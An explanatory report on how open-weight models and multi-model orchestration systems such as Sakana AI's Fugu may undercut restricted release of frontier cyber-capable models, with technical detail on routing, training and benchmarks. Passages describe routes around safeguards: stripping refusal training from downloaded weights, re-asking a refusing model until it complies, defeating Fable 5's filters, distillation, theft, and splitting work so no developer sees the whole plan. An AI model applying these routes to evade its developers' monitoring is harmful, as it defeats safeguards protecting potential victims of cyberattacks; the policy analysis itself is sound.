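# Orchestrated and open-weight AI systems and the containment of frontier capability

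## What are orchestrated and open-weight systems, and what is being contained?

Containment, in AI policy, means keeping a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it, either permanently or temporarily. During 2026, that capability has mostly been breaking into computers. Several frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given date, released or not) can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, and write exploits, which are working code that uses those flaws to do something unauthorised. Their developers have responded with restricted release, which gives only approved users access to the model or to its dangerous functions. Two kinds of system may make these restrictions ineffective. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. An orchestrated system combines several models that are already available, with the aim of outperforming any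 one of them.

The dispute developed between April and July 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer would give only to selected organisations for defensive work. In June the company launched two successors, Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for the public. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department ended the control on 30 June, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. On 22 June the Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu, an orchestration service, which the company's *Sakana Fugu* advertised as frontier capability "without the risk of export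 controls". Moonshot AI of Beijing unveiled the open-weight Kimi K3 on 16 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, and put its weights online on 27 July.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model computes its answers from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and whatever the model can do afterwards is stored in them. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters; Fortune earlier reported 2.7 trillion. At one byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes. A file of that size fits on a consumer hard drive, but running the model takes many data-centre chips working together.

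The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which programs exchange data, without getting access to the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, but may still keep its training data and code secret and may attach conditions. For example, Willison (2026) noted that Kimi K3's licence requires larger companies that sell the model as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Willison also noted that Moonshot uses the term "open weight" and avoids "open source".

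A developer that holds the model file keeps a good deal of control after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says a host can monitor use, limit its rate, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse, chiefly refusal training (which teaches a model to decline harmful requests), classifiers that sort requests, monitoring and account checks. Anthropic has used most of these powers on Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, its classifiers flag requests about subjects including cyber security, biology and chemistry, and the service then refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model. The company keeps business customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the filters. When the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic could withdraw a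 product that, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), had gone out to hundreds of millions of people.

Moonshot has no such switch for Kimi K3. On the day the weights appeared, Willison counted seven companies already selling the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, and anybody with enough hardware could run a private copy. A ban or a new filter at Moonshot binds only Moonshot's own customers. Whoever holds a copy can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), remove its safety mechanisms, compress it for cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that uses tools, and pass the result on without the developer knowing. Copies of the weights keep their refusal training, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes that training as often easy to reverse.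 When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, AISI's testers only had to ask again a few times before it complied.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that hardware confines local use to small models, which are typically weaker than the closed-weight frontier. That is true for a person with one machine, but much less true once several hosts rent out the largest open-weight models by the request. Those hosts can also monitor their customers, but nobody can make all of them do it, and a group with its own servers can avoid that monitoring altogether.

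Open-weight models also have uses that hosted services cannot match. A hospital or a ministry can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a narrow job, and rely on it staying available and unchanged. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones, a risk that the events of 12 June made much more concrete.

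### One task, several models

Suppose a company wants a program that merges two customer databases without losing or duplicating any customers. One model reads the request and draws up a plan to match records by email address, then by name and postcode, and to set doubtful cases aside. A second model writes the code. A third reads the code, runs it on test data and reports that customers with no email address are missing. The second model uses the report to correct the fault, and the loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

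In orchestration, a program or a trained model divides a task among several models, checks their work and combines it. The orchestrator is the component that decides which model does what. The models it calls are worker models, and together they make up the pool. In the simplest case, a programmer fixes the roles in advance. Sakana AI trained Fugu's orchestrator, itself a language model, to decide when to answer alone and when to call other models. Each worker usually also has a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory, feedback and repeated attempts. A single model with a good scaffold can also plan, write and test, so a strong result from an orchestrated system does not by itself prove that the mixture of models produced it.

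Sakana AI claims that its larger version, Fugu Ultra, matches Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning tests, although its pool of models includes neither. Sakana produced the Fugu scores itself and took the other models' scores from their developers.

When an orchestrated system uses closed-weight models as workers, their developers keep some control over it. Each developer can still refuse a request or close the account, but the company whose model writes one function may never see the plan that the function serves. If the workers are downloaded open-weight models, their developers lose even this partial control.

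### What containment is for

People who argue over whether containment "works" often have different aims in mind: preventing access permanently, delaying it, or determining who gets the capability first.

Permanent prevention is the hardest claim to defend, and few of those involved make it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) said that limiting the spread of AI code was unlikely to succeed fully, partly because well-resourced actors can turn to espionage. Anthropic wrote in April that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread. Prevention is more plausible against people with few skills and little money, who cannot train or steal a model and depend on what others make available. It works against them until someone publishes an open-weight model that is good enough for their purposes.

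Delay is the more common aim. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls this the canonical case of using time as a policy instrument. AISI describes a "preparation time" in which defenders with the best closed-weight models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. The value of this delay depends on who has to wait. Commey models the wait for a substitute as random, with a constant rate *λ* and therefore an average of 1/*λ* years. In this model, restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than ordinary defenders if and only if the attackers' rate is higher. The baseline average waits are 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 for defenders, but these figures are assumed and have not been measured. The result also does not show that release is better, because open publication gives the capability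 to casual attackers who would otherwise have no substitute.

Deciding who goes first is a different matter from deciding how long everyone else waits. A developer could hand a model to banks and software maintainers a month before general sale, or keep it with them indefinitely. The stated purpose in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* overview is a "head start" for defenders. Commey sets out what such a window must achieve:

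*T*ₚ < min(*T*ₛ, *τ*)

Here *T*ₚ is when the chosen defenders have their protection in place, *T*ₛ is when attackers obtain a substitute, and *τ* is the date of public release. Having the model does not count as protection. If a maintainer finds a flaw in April but users do not install the repair until December, the window has not protected them, even though the access list was perfect.

In practice, restricted release mixes these aims. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but said it eventually wanted users to have models of that class at scale, once it had better safeguards. Much of the thinking behind the arrangement comes from "structured access", the idea, associated with the researcher Toby Shevlane, that developers should keep dangerous capabilities behind interfaces where they can log and limit use. Unlike a head start, structured access has no built-in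 end date.

### How a withheld capability reaches others

Keeping one model's weights secret leaves several routes to what the model can do.

*Combining available models.* An orchestrator may bring a pool of weaker models up to the level of the withheld one. This requires no secrets and, in its simplest form, no training. It can begin as soon as good enough worker models are on sale, which is why Fugu could appear within weeks of the models it was meant to match.

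Frontier capability can spread through independent training, when another developer builds an equally good model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of whoever spends most on computing power, then spread as training gets cheaper and more developers can afford the same performance. If the new developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else gets the capability at once. The capability lag is the time between a closed-weight model reaching a given level and an open-weight model reaching it. For cyber skills, the lag is a matter of months, according to both AISI's measurements and Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

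In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by training it on the teacher's outputs. This requires a large supply of the teacher's answers, which is hard to get when only a few dozen trusted partners have access to the model. Models on general sale are exposed, which is why Fable 5's classifiers screen for distillation as well as hacking. OpenAI has reported that groups have tried to distil its models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

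*Theft.* A thief who copies the weights gets the withheld model itself, with no lag and no loss of quality, and can then remove its safeguards. According to Commey, state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors may be able to steal the weights.

An outsider can also buy access through an approved intermediary. And since Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with filters added, a method of defeating the filters would expose some of what Anthropic withholds. As Anthropic understood it, the June order arose from a report of such a method.

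In Commey's model, if each of these routes works independently at its own constant rate, the combined rate is their sum. For example, if four routes would each take four years on average to produce an adequate substitute, the first substitute would arrive in one year on average. Closing one route completely would raise that average only to sixteen months. These figures are illustrative, and assuming independence favors the case for restrictions, because one event, such as a leaked training method, can speed up several routes at once. What counts as an "adequate substitute" also depends on the task. A model may match the withheld one at finding flaws but fall well short at carrying out an intrusion from start to finish.

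### Why cyber offence is the test case

Cyber offence is unusually easy to measure because an exploit either works or fails, and testers can set problems of graded difficulty. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed-weight models uses 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded novice and the hardest to someone with a decade of experience in the field. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for testing attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The ranges have no active defenders, so success on them is weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-defended company than a poorly defended one.

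The same skill also serves both attackers and defenders. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let attackers remotely crash any machine running it. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but in other hands the same search would have ended in an attack. Containment in cybersecurity therefore always withholds something from defenders too. A coalition including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta has argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', as *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts. Biology may be different. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that attackers there could keep the advantage even against superior defensive models.

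Restrictions are already in force, so their effects can be observed. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers on 5 November. Later that month, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Mythos Preview was still not in general release and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model.

How much harm an uncontained model would do is less settled. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that an accidental open-weight release of Mythos in April would have been bearable, speeding up existing problems more than creating a new level of risk. His evidence was that there had been little visible damage more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model he judged to have crossed the same threshold. That is a short time to judge by,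 because an attacker who has an exploit still needs to deliver it to a victim. By 30 October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the claim but said he was nervous about it.

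## How does an orchestration system work, step by step?

Orchestration does not change the worker models. The orchestrator sends them text and reads the text they return, so it can use a model behind a company's API as easily as a downloaded one. Systems decide which model gets which text in different ways, from fixed rules to trained models that make a new choice for each request.

### Rules that a programmer can write

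Routing sends each request to one model. A crude router might send anything that contains code to one model and everything else to another, while a learned router predicts from the wording which model is most likely to answer correctly. Only one model runs, so a request costs about as much as it would without the router. Even a perfect router can't help if no model in the pool can answer the question, and a poor one can do worse than picking models at random. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun et al., 2025) reports that the learned router RouterDC scored 0.28 on a set of real-world reasoning questions, while random selection scored 0.32.

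Majority voting puts the same question to several models, or several times to one model, and takes the most common answer. Suppose that three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Voting has raised accuracy from 70% to 78%. If each model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35%, which is worse than asking one model. The calculation also assumes that the models make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because models that learned from much the same text tend to share mistakes. Voting also needs equivalent answers to match exactly, so it suits numerical answers better than programs, because two correct programs are almost never identical.

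In draft and critique, one model writes an answer, another lists its faults, and the first revises. A single model can also play both parts. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, used the single-model version as a baseline, prompting each model up to five times to improve its answer while showing it all its earlier attempts. The method helps when faults are easier to find than to avoid, which is often the case with code because the critic can run the program and read the error. However, a mistaken critique can lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

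Passing hard cases to a stronger model is mainly a way to save money. A cheap model tries first, and the system calls an expensive one only if some check fails. If the cheap call costs 1 unit, the expensive call costs 10, and 30% of requests go on to the second model, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units instead of 10. The check matters because wrong answers that pass it never reach the second model. A failing test is a good signal that an answer is wrong, and much stronger than the model's own statement of confidence. The system can outperform the expensive model only on requests that the cheap model gets right and the expensive one would have got wrong.

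Programmers can also combine these rules. In a published method called Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer and one fixed model merges their answers. Xu and colleagues found that it scored 0.83 on competition mathematics but only 0.39 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, where their own system scored 0.61 under the same limits. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) attributes the weakness to the fixed merging model, because the whole system struggles to outperform that model on tasks outside its strengths. Sakana sells a competing product, but the weakness does follow from the design.

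### TRINITY, a small coordinator that assigns roles

In December 2025, researchers at Sakana AI published TRINITY, a coordinator for AI models. At each step, it reads the conversation so far, picks a model to call and one of three roles to give it, and adds the model's answer to the conversation.

The coordinator is built on Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight language model with about 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than most of the models it directs. TRINITY uses this model's hidden state and discards the text it writes. The hidden state is a list of 1,024 numbers into which the model has condensed the text up to a given position, just before it produces the next word. A small matrix, called a head, turns these numbers into ten scores, one for each of the seven models in the pool and one for each of the three roles. The head has 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 trainable weights.

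Training also adjusts one layer inside the small model. Any weight matrix can be split into a set of directions and a strength for each direction, called a singular value. Xu and colleagues fixed the directions and trained only the strengths, which kept the total number of trainable parameters under 20,000.

The three roles are Thinker, Worker and Verifier. A Thinker proposes a plan or criticises the work so far. A Worker (here the role, not the general term for any model in the pool) carries out part of the task, such as a derivation or some code. A Verifier checks the accumulated solution and returns either "accept" or "revise", with a diagnosis if it has one. The process stops when a Verifier accepts or when it reaches the turn limit, which was five in the main tests. In the researchers' example, a problem about depreciation, a Thinker splits up the task, a Worker does the calculation,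 and a Verifier checks it and points out edge cases.

So small a head can direct much larger models partly because the hidden states already separate different kinds of question. A simple linear classifier could use them to tell, without error, which of four training sets a question came from. Recognising the kind of question is easier than predicting which model will solve it, but where one model clearly outperforms the others on one kind of question, a router can choose well mostly by recognising the kind.

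In the headline result, also from December 2025, TRINITY solved 86.2% of LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt. GPT-5 alone solved 83.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 46.5%. The test set had 175 problems, so TRINITY solved about four more than GPT-5. The pool also contained open-weight models, but the trained coordinator used only the three closed-weight ones for this task.

Increasing the limit from 2 turns to 6 raised the score from 0.823 to 0.863. With two turns, the system did slightly worse than GPT-5 alone, and it overtook GPT-5 only by making more calls. Xu and colleagues tried to account for the extra calls by giving single models five times the output length or five rounds of self-revision, and they report that TRINITY still scored higher. Mixing models did not help on every task. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three roles, the system scored 43.0 on the real-world reasoning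 questions, compared with 40.7 for the full pool.

The roles seem to matter, since removing them lowered the score by 6 points on mathematics and about 3 on coding. TRINITY reads the hidden state at the next-to-last position of the small model's output. Reading the last position instead lowered the coding score by over 10 points. The researchers think this is because the last position often holds only an end-of-text marker, which carries little meaning. TRINITY could write plans that involved tools but could not use any tools itself, which would have ruled it out as a coding assistant.

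### Fugu, one worker per turn

When Sakana AI opened Fugu to testers in April 2026, it described the service as a development of both TRINITY and a second research system, the Conductor. According to the June technical report, the faster model, plain Fugu, builds on TRINITY, while Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor. This division may not have lasted, since Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), published in September, describes the two newer products as one core architecture with two different aims. The news summary *fugu blends models task by task* lists the orchestration recipes, datasets, architectures and parameter counts as undisclosed, so outsiders can follow the method but could not rebuild the product from it.

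Fugu drops TRINITY's roles. Its head produces one score for each worker model, and the system sends the request to the selected worker. Choosing only a model keeps the decision simple and quick, and Fugu can read the hidden state at an early position without waiting for the orchestrator to write anything. Fugu chooses again at every turn, so a long coding task can pass through several models, one at a time. In this design, plain Fugu never answers a request itself, but Fugu-Ultra's framework lets the orchestrator name itself as a worker.

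Training begins with single questions that have known answers. Sakana AI ran every worker several times on each question and averaged its rewards, giving worker *j* a mean reward *r*ⱼ. It then turned these means into a target distribution, which states how often the head should pick each worker:

*p*(*j*) = exp(*r*ⱼ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*r*ₖ/*τ*)

The sum runs over all the workers, and *τ* is a "temperature" that sets how sharply the target is concentrated on the best of them. Suppose three workers have mean rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and *τ* = 0.2. Dividing the rewards by *τ* gives 4, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4, so the targets are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. With *τ* = 1 the targets would be flatter, at about 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. With *τ* = 0.05 the best worker's target would be about 0.98.

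Training then adjusts the head and the singular values to bring Fugu's probabilities close to these targets. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The targets preserve the information that the second worker is nearly as good as the first and the third is poor, which would be lost if the first were labelled "correct" and the other two "wrong". Those labels would also depend on luck whenever two workers were almost equal, because a few more trial runs could reverse their order.

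### Evolution on whole coding tasks

A coding assistant opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error and tries again. Single questions capture little of this, so for the next stage Sakana AI collected real sessions from three coding assistants (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) and built complete tasks from them. Fugu selects a worker at each turn, up to a fixed limit, and the whole run earns 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it is not. According to the technical report, these runs revealed differences between models that test scores don't show. Some models reason and plan well but are unreliable at editing files or operating tools, while others with weaker scores are more reliable in a coding environment.

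This kind of reward is called sparse because the system gets only one number after many decisions. Sparse rewards make supervised training difficult, because someone has to label each turn with the worker that would have been best, and that depends on everything before and after the turn. With three workers and ten turns, a single task has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of choices. Gradient-based reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels, but it adjusts each parameter in proportion to its estimated effect on the reward, so it needs usable estimates. Xu and colleagues found that each parameter of their coordinator had only a tiny influence on the final reward, so the estimates were mostly noise.

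An evolution strategy does not need to know which turn or which parameter deserves the credit. It compares complete settings of the parameters by how often they lead to finished tasks. The one that Sakana AI used for both TRINITY and Fugu is sep-CMA-ES, the separable form of the "covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy". It starts each round from a parent setting *θ* and makes a population of variants:

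*θ*⁽ᵏ⁾ = *θ* + *σDz*⁽ᵏ⁾

Here *z*⁽ᵏ⁾ is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, drawn from a normal distribution. The step size *σ* sets how far the variants differ from the parent, and *D* scales the step for each parameter separately. The system runs each variant on real tasks several times and averages the results. It then ranks the variants and uses a weighted average of the best ones as the next parent.

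"Separable" means the method learns one scale per parameter and ignores how parameters vary together. For 10,000 parameters, it learns 10,000 numbers, while the full method would have to learn about 50 million. The shortcut is safe only if the parameters act roughly independently, and Xu and colleagues give evidence that in TRINITY they largely do.

In TRINITY, each round tested about 32 variants with 16 complete runs each, or about 512 runs in total. With only 16 runs, a variant that finishes 9 may be no better than one that finishes 7, which is one reason to average several good variants instead of keeping only the winner. Under comparable budgets, sep-CMA-ES scored 0.615 on LiveCodeBench, supervised training 0.592, random search 0.374 and REINFORCE, a basic gradient method, 0.253. The advantage over supervised training is small on these single questions. The stronger reason for choosing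 evolution is that supervised labels become impractical to produce over many turns. Fugu's supervised stage also helps by finding good starting parameters, so that evolution only has to refine them.

Sakana AI describes how the trained system, Fugu, handled one task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Fugu had GPT-5.5 fetch two versions of a program and begin to merge them. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved it, noticed that neither version contained the rule the task required, and worked out the rule. Sakana chose this example, so it shows how switching models works but not how often it helps.

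### Fugu-Ultra, a plan written in advance

Fugu-Ultra writes a plan, known as a workflow, before any worker starts. The idea comes from the Conductor, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Nielsen and colleagues presented in December 2025. Its output contains three lists of equal length: the subtasks in plain language, the worker for each subtask, and the earlier answers each worker will receive, called the access list. In a published example, the problem is to count the stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in the whole list. The Conductor assigns model 2 to devise an efficient algorithm, then assigns model 0 to write it in Python with access to model 2's answer.

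These three lists can express most of the simple rules from earlier. Four identical subtasks with empty access lists, followed by a comparison, amount to something like a vote. A chain where each worker receives the previous answer is draft and critique. The orchestrator can also choose a different model to write the final answer each time, which a fixed merger does not allow. In one of Sakana AI's examples, Gemini and GPT each gave a partly wrong answer to a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*, and a second call to Gemini combined the correct parts. On an advanced geometry problem, Fugu-Ultra gave the final step to GPT, which settled a disagreement between Gemini and Opus by redoing the calculation.

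Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on only 960 problems. It scored 83.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 82.9% for GPT-5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8% for its best worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could use up to five steps but averaged three, using fewer for factual questions and more for difficult code. The researchers also trained a version with 3 billion parameters, which learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions but scored lower. They attribute the difference to the larger model's better-written instructions, which suggests that performance depends on how well the model instructs its workers as well as which ones it chooses.

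Further training on random subsets of the pool taught the Conductor to work with whatever models are available. Using only open-weight workers, it outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, with a cap on how much each model could write. In another variation, the Conductor could call itself, read the result of its first plan and write a new one. This raised its score on BigCodeBench, another coding test, from 37.8 to 40.0 with fewer than twice as many calls, but made no difference on a mathematics competition.

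Fugu-Ultra applies the same scheme to workers that can use tools. Its plans have up to five steps, and its pool includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Within its step, each worker may act on the user's files and programs any number of times, which can take a while. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ethan Mollick, who called Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow" after his usual coding tests took 30 minutes.

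#### Rewarding a plan

During training, a plan earns one of three rewards:

- 0 if the system cannot read the three lists from the orchestrator's output
- 0.5 if the plan is readable but its final answer is wrong
- 1 if the final answer is right

The middle value gives an untrained orchestrator something to learn from. At first, its plans may rarely solve the problem, and if every failure earned 0, a readable plan that failed would earn the same as gibberish.

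The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares plans for the same problem with one another. The orchestrator writes a group of plans, the workers carry them out, and each plan *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ. Its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.625. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.6875, and dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.415. Dividing each plan's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training makes the first two plans more likely and the other two less likely, and it pushes hardest against the unreadable plan, which earned 0.

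A plan's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group, so the same reward can count for or against it. If the system can read a plan but the plan fails, and it earns 0.5 while the other three earn 0, its advantage is +1.73. The orchestrator therefore learns to write plans that the system can read early in training, and plans that work later. If all four plans earn the same reward, the orchestrator learns nothing from the group, so problems that are far too easy or far too hard are not useful for training.

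The advantage then enters the training objective together with a second quantity. Sakana AI's printed formula uses the letter *r* for both this quantity and the reward, which makes the formula hard to follow. In standard GRPO the second quantity is a ratio, *ρ*ᵢ: the probability that the updated orchestrator would write plan *i*, divided by the probability under the version that actually wrote it. With separate symbols, each plan contributes

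min( *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ )

and training maximises the average of these contributions. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2, a plan with an advantage of +0.90 can contribute at most 1.2 × 0.90 = 1.08, so making it more than 20% likelier brings no further gain. This limits how far the orchestrator can move on the strength of one small group of plans. GRPO usually also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but Sakana AI left that out.

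### What each worker can see

Tool use requires more record-keeping with several models than with one, because the system has to work out where to send each result. In Fugu-Ultra, any worker can request a tool call, such as running a test, so the system has to record which worker made the request, which step it was on, and which earlier answers it was allowed to see. It then returns the result to that worker with the right history.

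Within a workflow, a worker sees only its own record of actions and whatever the access list grants it. This restriction is meant to prevent a failure that Sakana AI calls "orchestration collapse". If every worker could read the full record, the first one to explore the user's files would set the direction for the rest. For example, a second model that reads twenty steps of work on the server code will probably continue that work, which adds the cost of another model without adding an independent view of the problem.

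In one of Sakana's cases, the task was to fix a faulty error message in Teleport, a program for controlling access to computers. Opus traced the fault deep into the server code but could get no further. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT take a fresh look at the problem, and GPT found that the fault was in the client program, where two processes were interfering with each other. Opus used that finding to write the fix.

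Fugu-Ultra shares memory between workflows, so workers in a later workflow can read the tool calls from earlier ones. If workflows were completely isolated, new workers would have to search the same folders again when the user asked for a second change. Sharing memory presumably also means that, from the user's second request onwards, the developer of one worker model could receive much of what the other models did before.

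### An invented example: one bug from request to repair

Imagine an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice. The owner asks Fugu-Ultra to find the cause and repair it, and the orchestrator writes this plan:

| Step | Subtask | Worker | Earlier answers it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduce the double charge and explain it | GPT-5.5 | None |
| 2 | Work out from the code how one order could lead to two charges | Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
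| 3 | Compare the explanations and settle on a cause | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Write a repair and a test | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| 5 | Try to break the repair, correct it if necessary, and report | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 and 4 |

GPT-5.5 runs the shop's program with a slow connection to the bank and gets two charges. It concludes that the server stops waiting and sends the payment again. Opus, which has not received this answer, reads the code and finds that a customer who clicks "Pay" twice also sends two requests. Gemini receives both explanations and finds that, in both cases, the shop gives every attempt a new payment number, so the bank cannot recognise the second as a repeat of the first.

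In step 4, GPT-5.5 changes the program so that each order keeps one payment number, and its test passes. In step 5, Opus asks to run a harsher test with two requests at the same instant. The system returns the result to Opus, which shows two charges again because both requests looked for an existing payment number before either had stored one. Opus adds a database rule that forbids a second number for the same order, repeats the test successfully, and writes the reply to the owner. If the owner then asks whether refunds have the same fault, the orchestrator writes a new plan, and its workers can look up where the payment code is and how to run the tests.

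Plain Fugu would handle the bug without a plan. Its head might score GPT-5.5 highest for the first several turns, while the work consists of reading and editing code. If the harsher test failed, the error report would enter the conversation and change the hidden state, and Opus might then score highest. This approach would be faster and cheaper, but no second model would examine the code independently at the start, and the harsher test would happen only if the worker in charge initiated it.

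If the bug were a training task, Fugu-Ultra's plan would receive a reward of 1. A three-step plan that produced the same repair would also receive 1, because the reward does not penalize extra calls.

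## How close do orchestrated systems come to the frontier, and where does the gain come from?

In June 2026, Sakana AI published scores for Fugu-Ultra, plain Fugu and three of their workers on eleven benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). The table gives the scores in per cent, and its last column shows only the best of the three workers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best worker |
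|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Long repairs and changes to real software | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Multi-step work on the command line | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Harder contest problems | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions from many fields | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
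| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about charts in scientific papers | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode | Programs for scientific problems | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking | Conversations with bank customers | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | Questions about long documents | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
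| MRCRv2 | Finding particular items in a very long text | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra outscored every worker on seven benchmarks, tied the best worker on one and scored slightly lower on three. Its biggest leads, of about 4 to 5 points, are on programming tasks. Its lead on Humanity's Last Exam is five questions out of 2,500, and chance alone can easily move such a score by a full point. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a 1.2-point lead there is two or three questions.

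This is a demanding comparison, because the best worker changes from row to row and no single model has the best score in every row. Over the eleven benchmarks, GPT-5.5 averaged 70.5, Opus 4.8 70.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.5. Someone who used the best worker for each benchmark would have averaged 72.8, while Fugu-Ultra averaged 74.4. By this rough measure, knowing which model is good at which kind of work would be enough to get about 60% of Fugu-Ultra's lead over GPT-5.5. The other 40% has to come from what happens within a benchmark, such as choosing a model for each task or having one model check another. Plain Fugu averaged 71.9, slightly less than using the best worker for each benchmark.

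Two benchmarks account for most of plain Fugu's shortfall. It scored ten points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and eight points below GPT-5.5 on MRCRv2. Its 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro is close to GPT-5.5's 58.6, as we would expect if Fugu gave GPT-5.5 nearly all of the work, although other mixtures of good and bad model choices could produce the same score.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Sakana AI took the workers' scores from several sources, including their developers for SWE-Bench Pro and the testing companies Vals AI and Artificial Analysis for LiveCodeBench and SciCode. Scores for the same model can differ between sources by more than the leads in the table. When Sakana opened Fugu to testers in April, it reported a SWE-Bench Pro score of 48.4 for Gemini 3.1, run in a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. In June, it used Google's score of 54.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The June comparison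 may therefore be unfair to Fugu-Ultra, which ran in mini-SWE-agent while its workers were tested in their developers' own setups.

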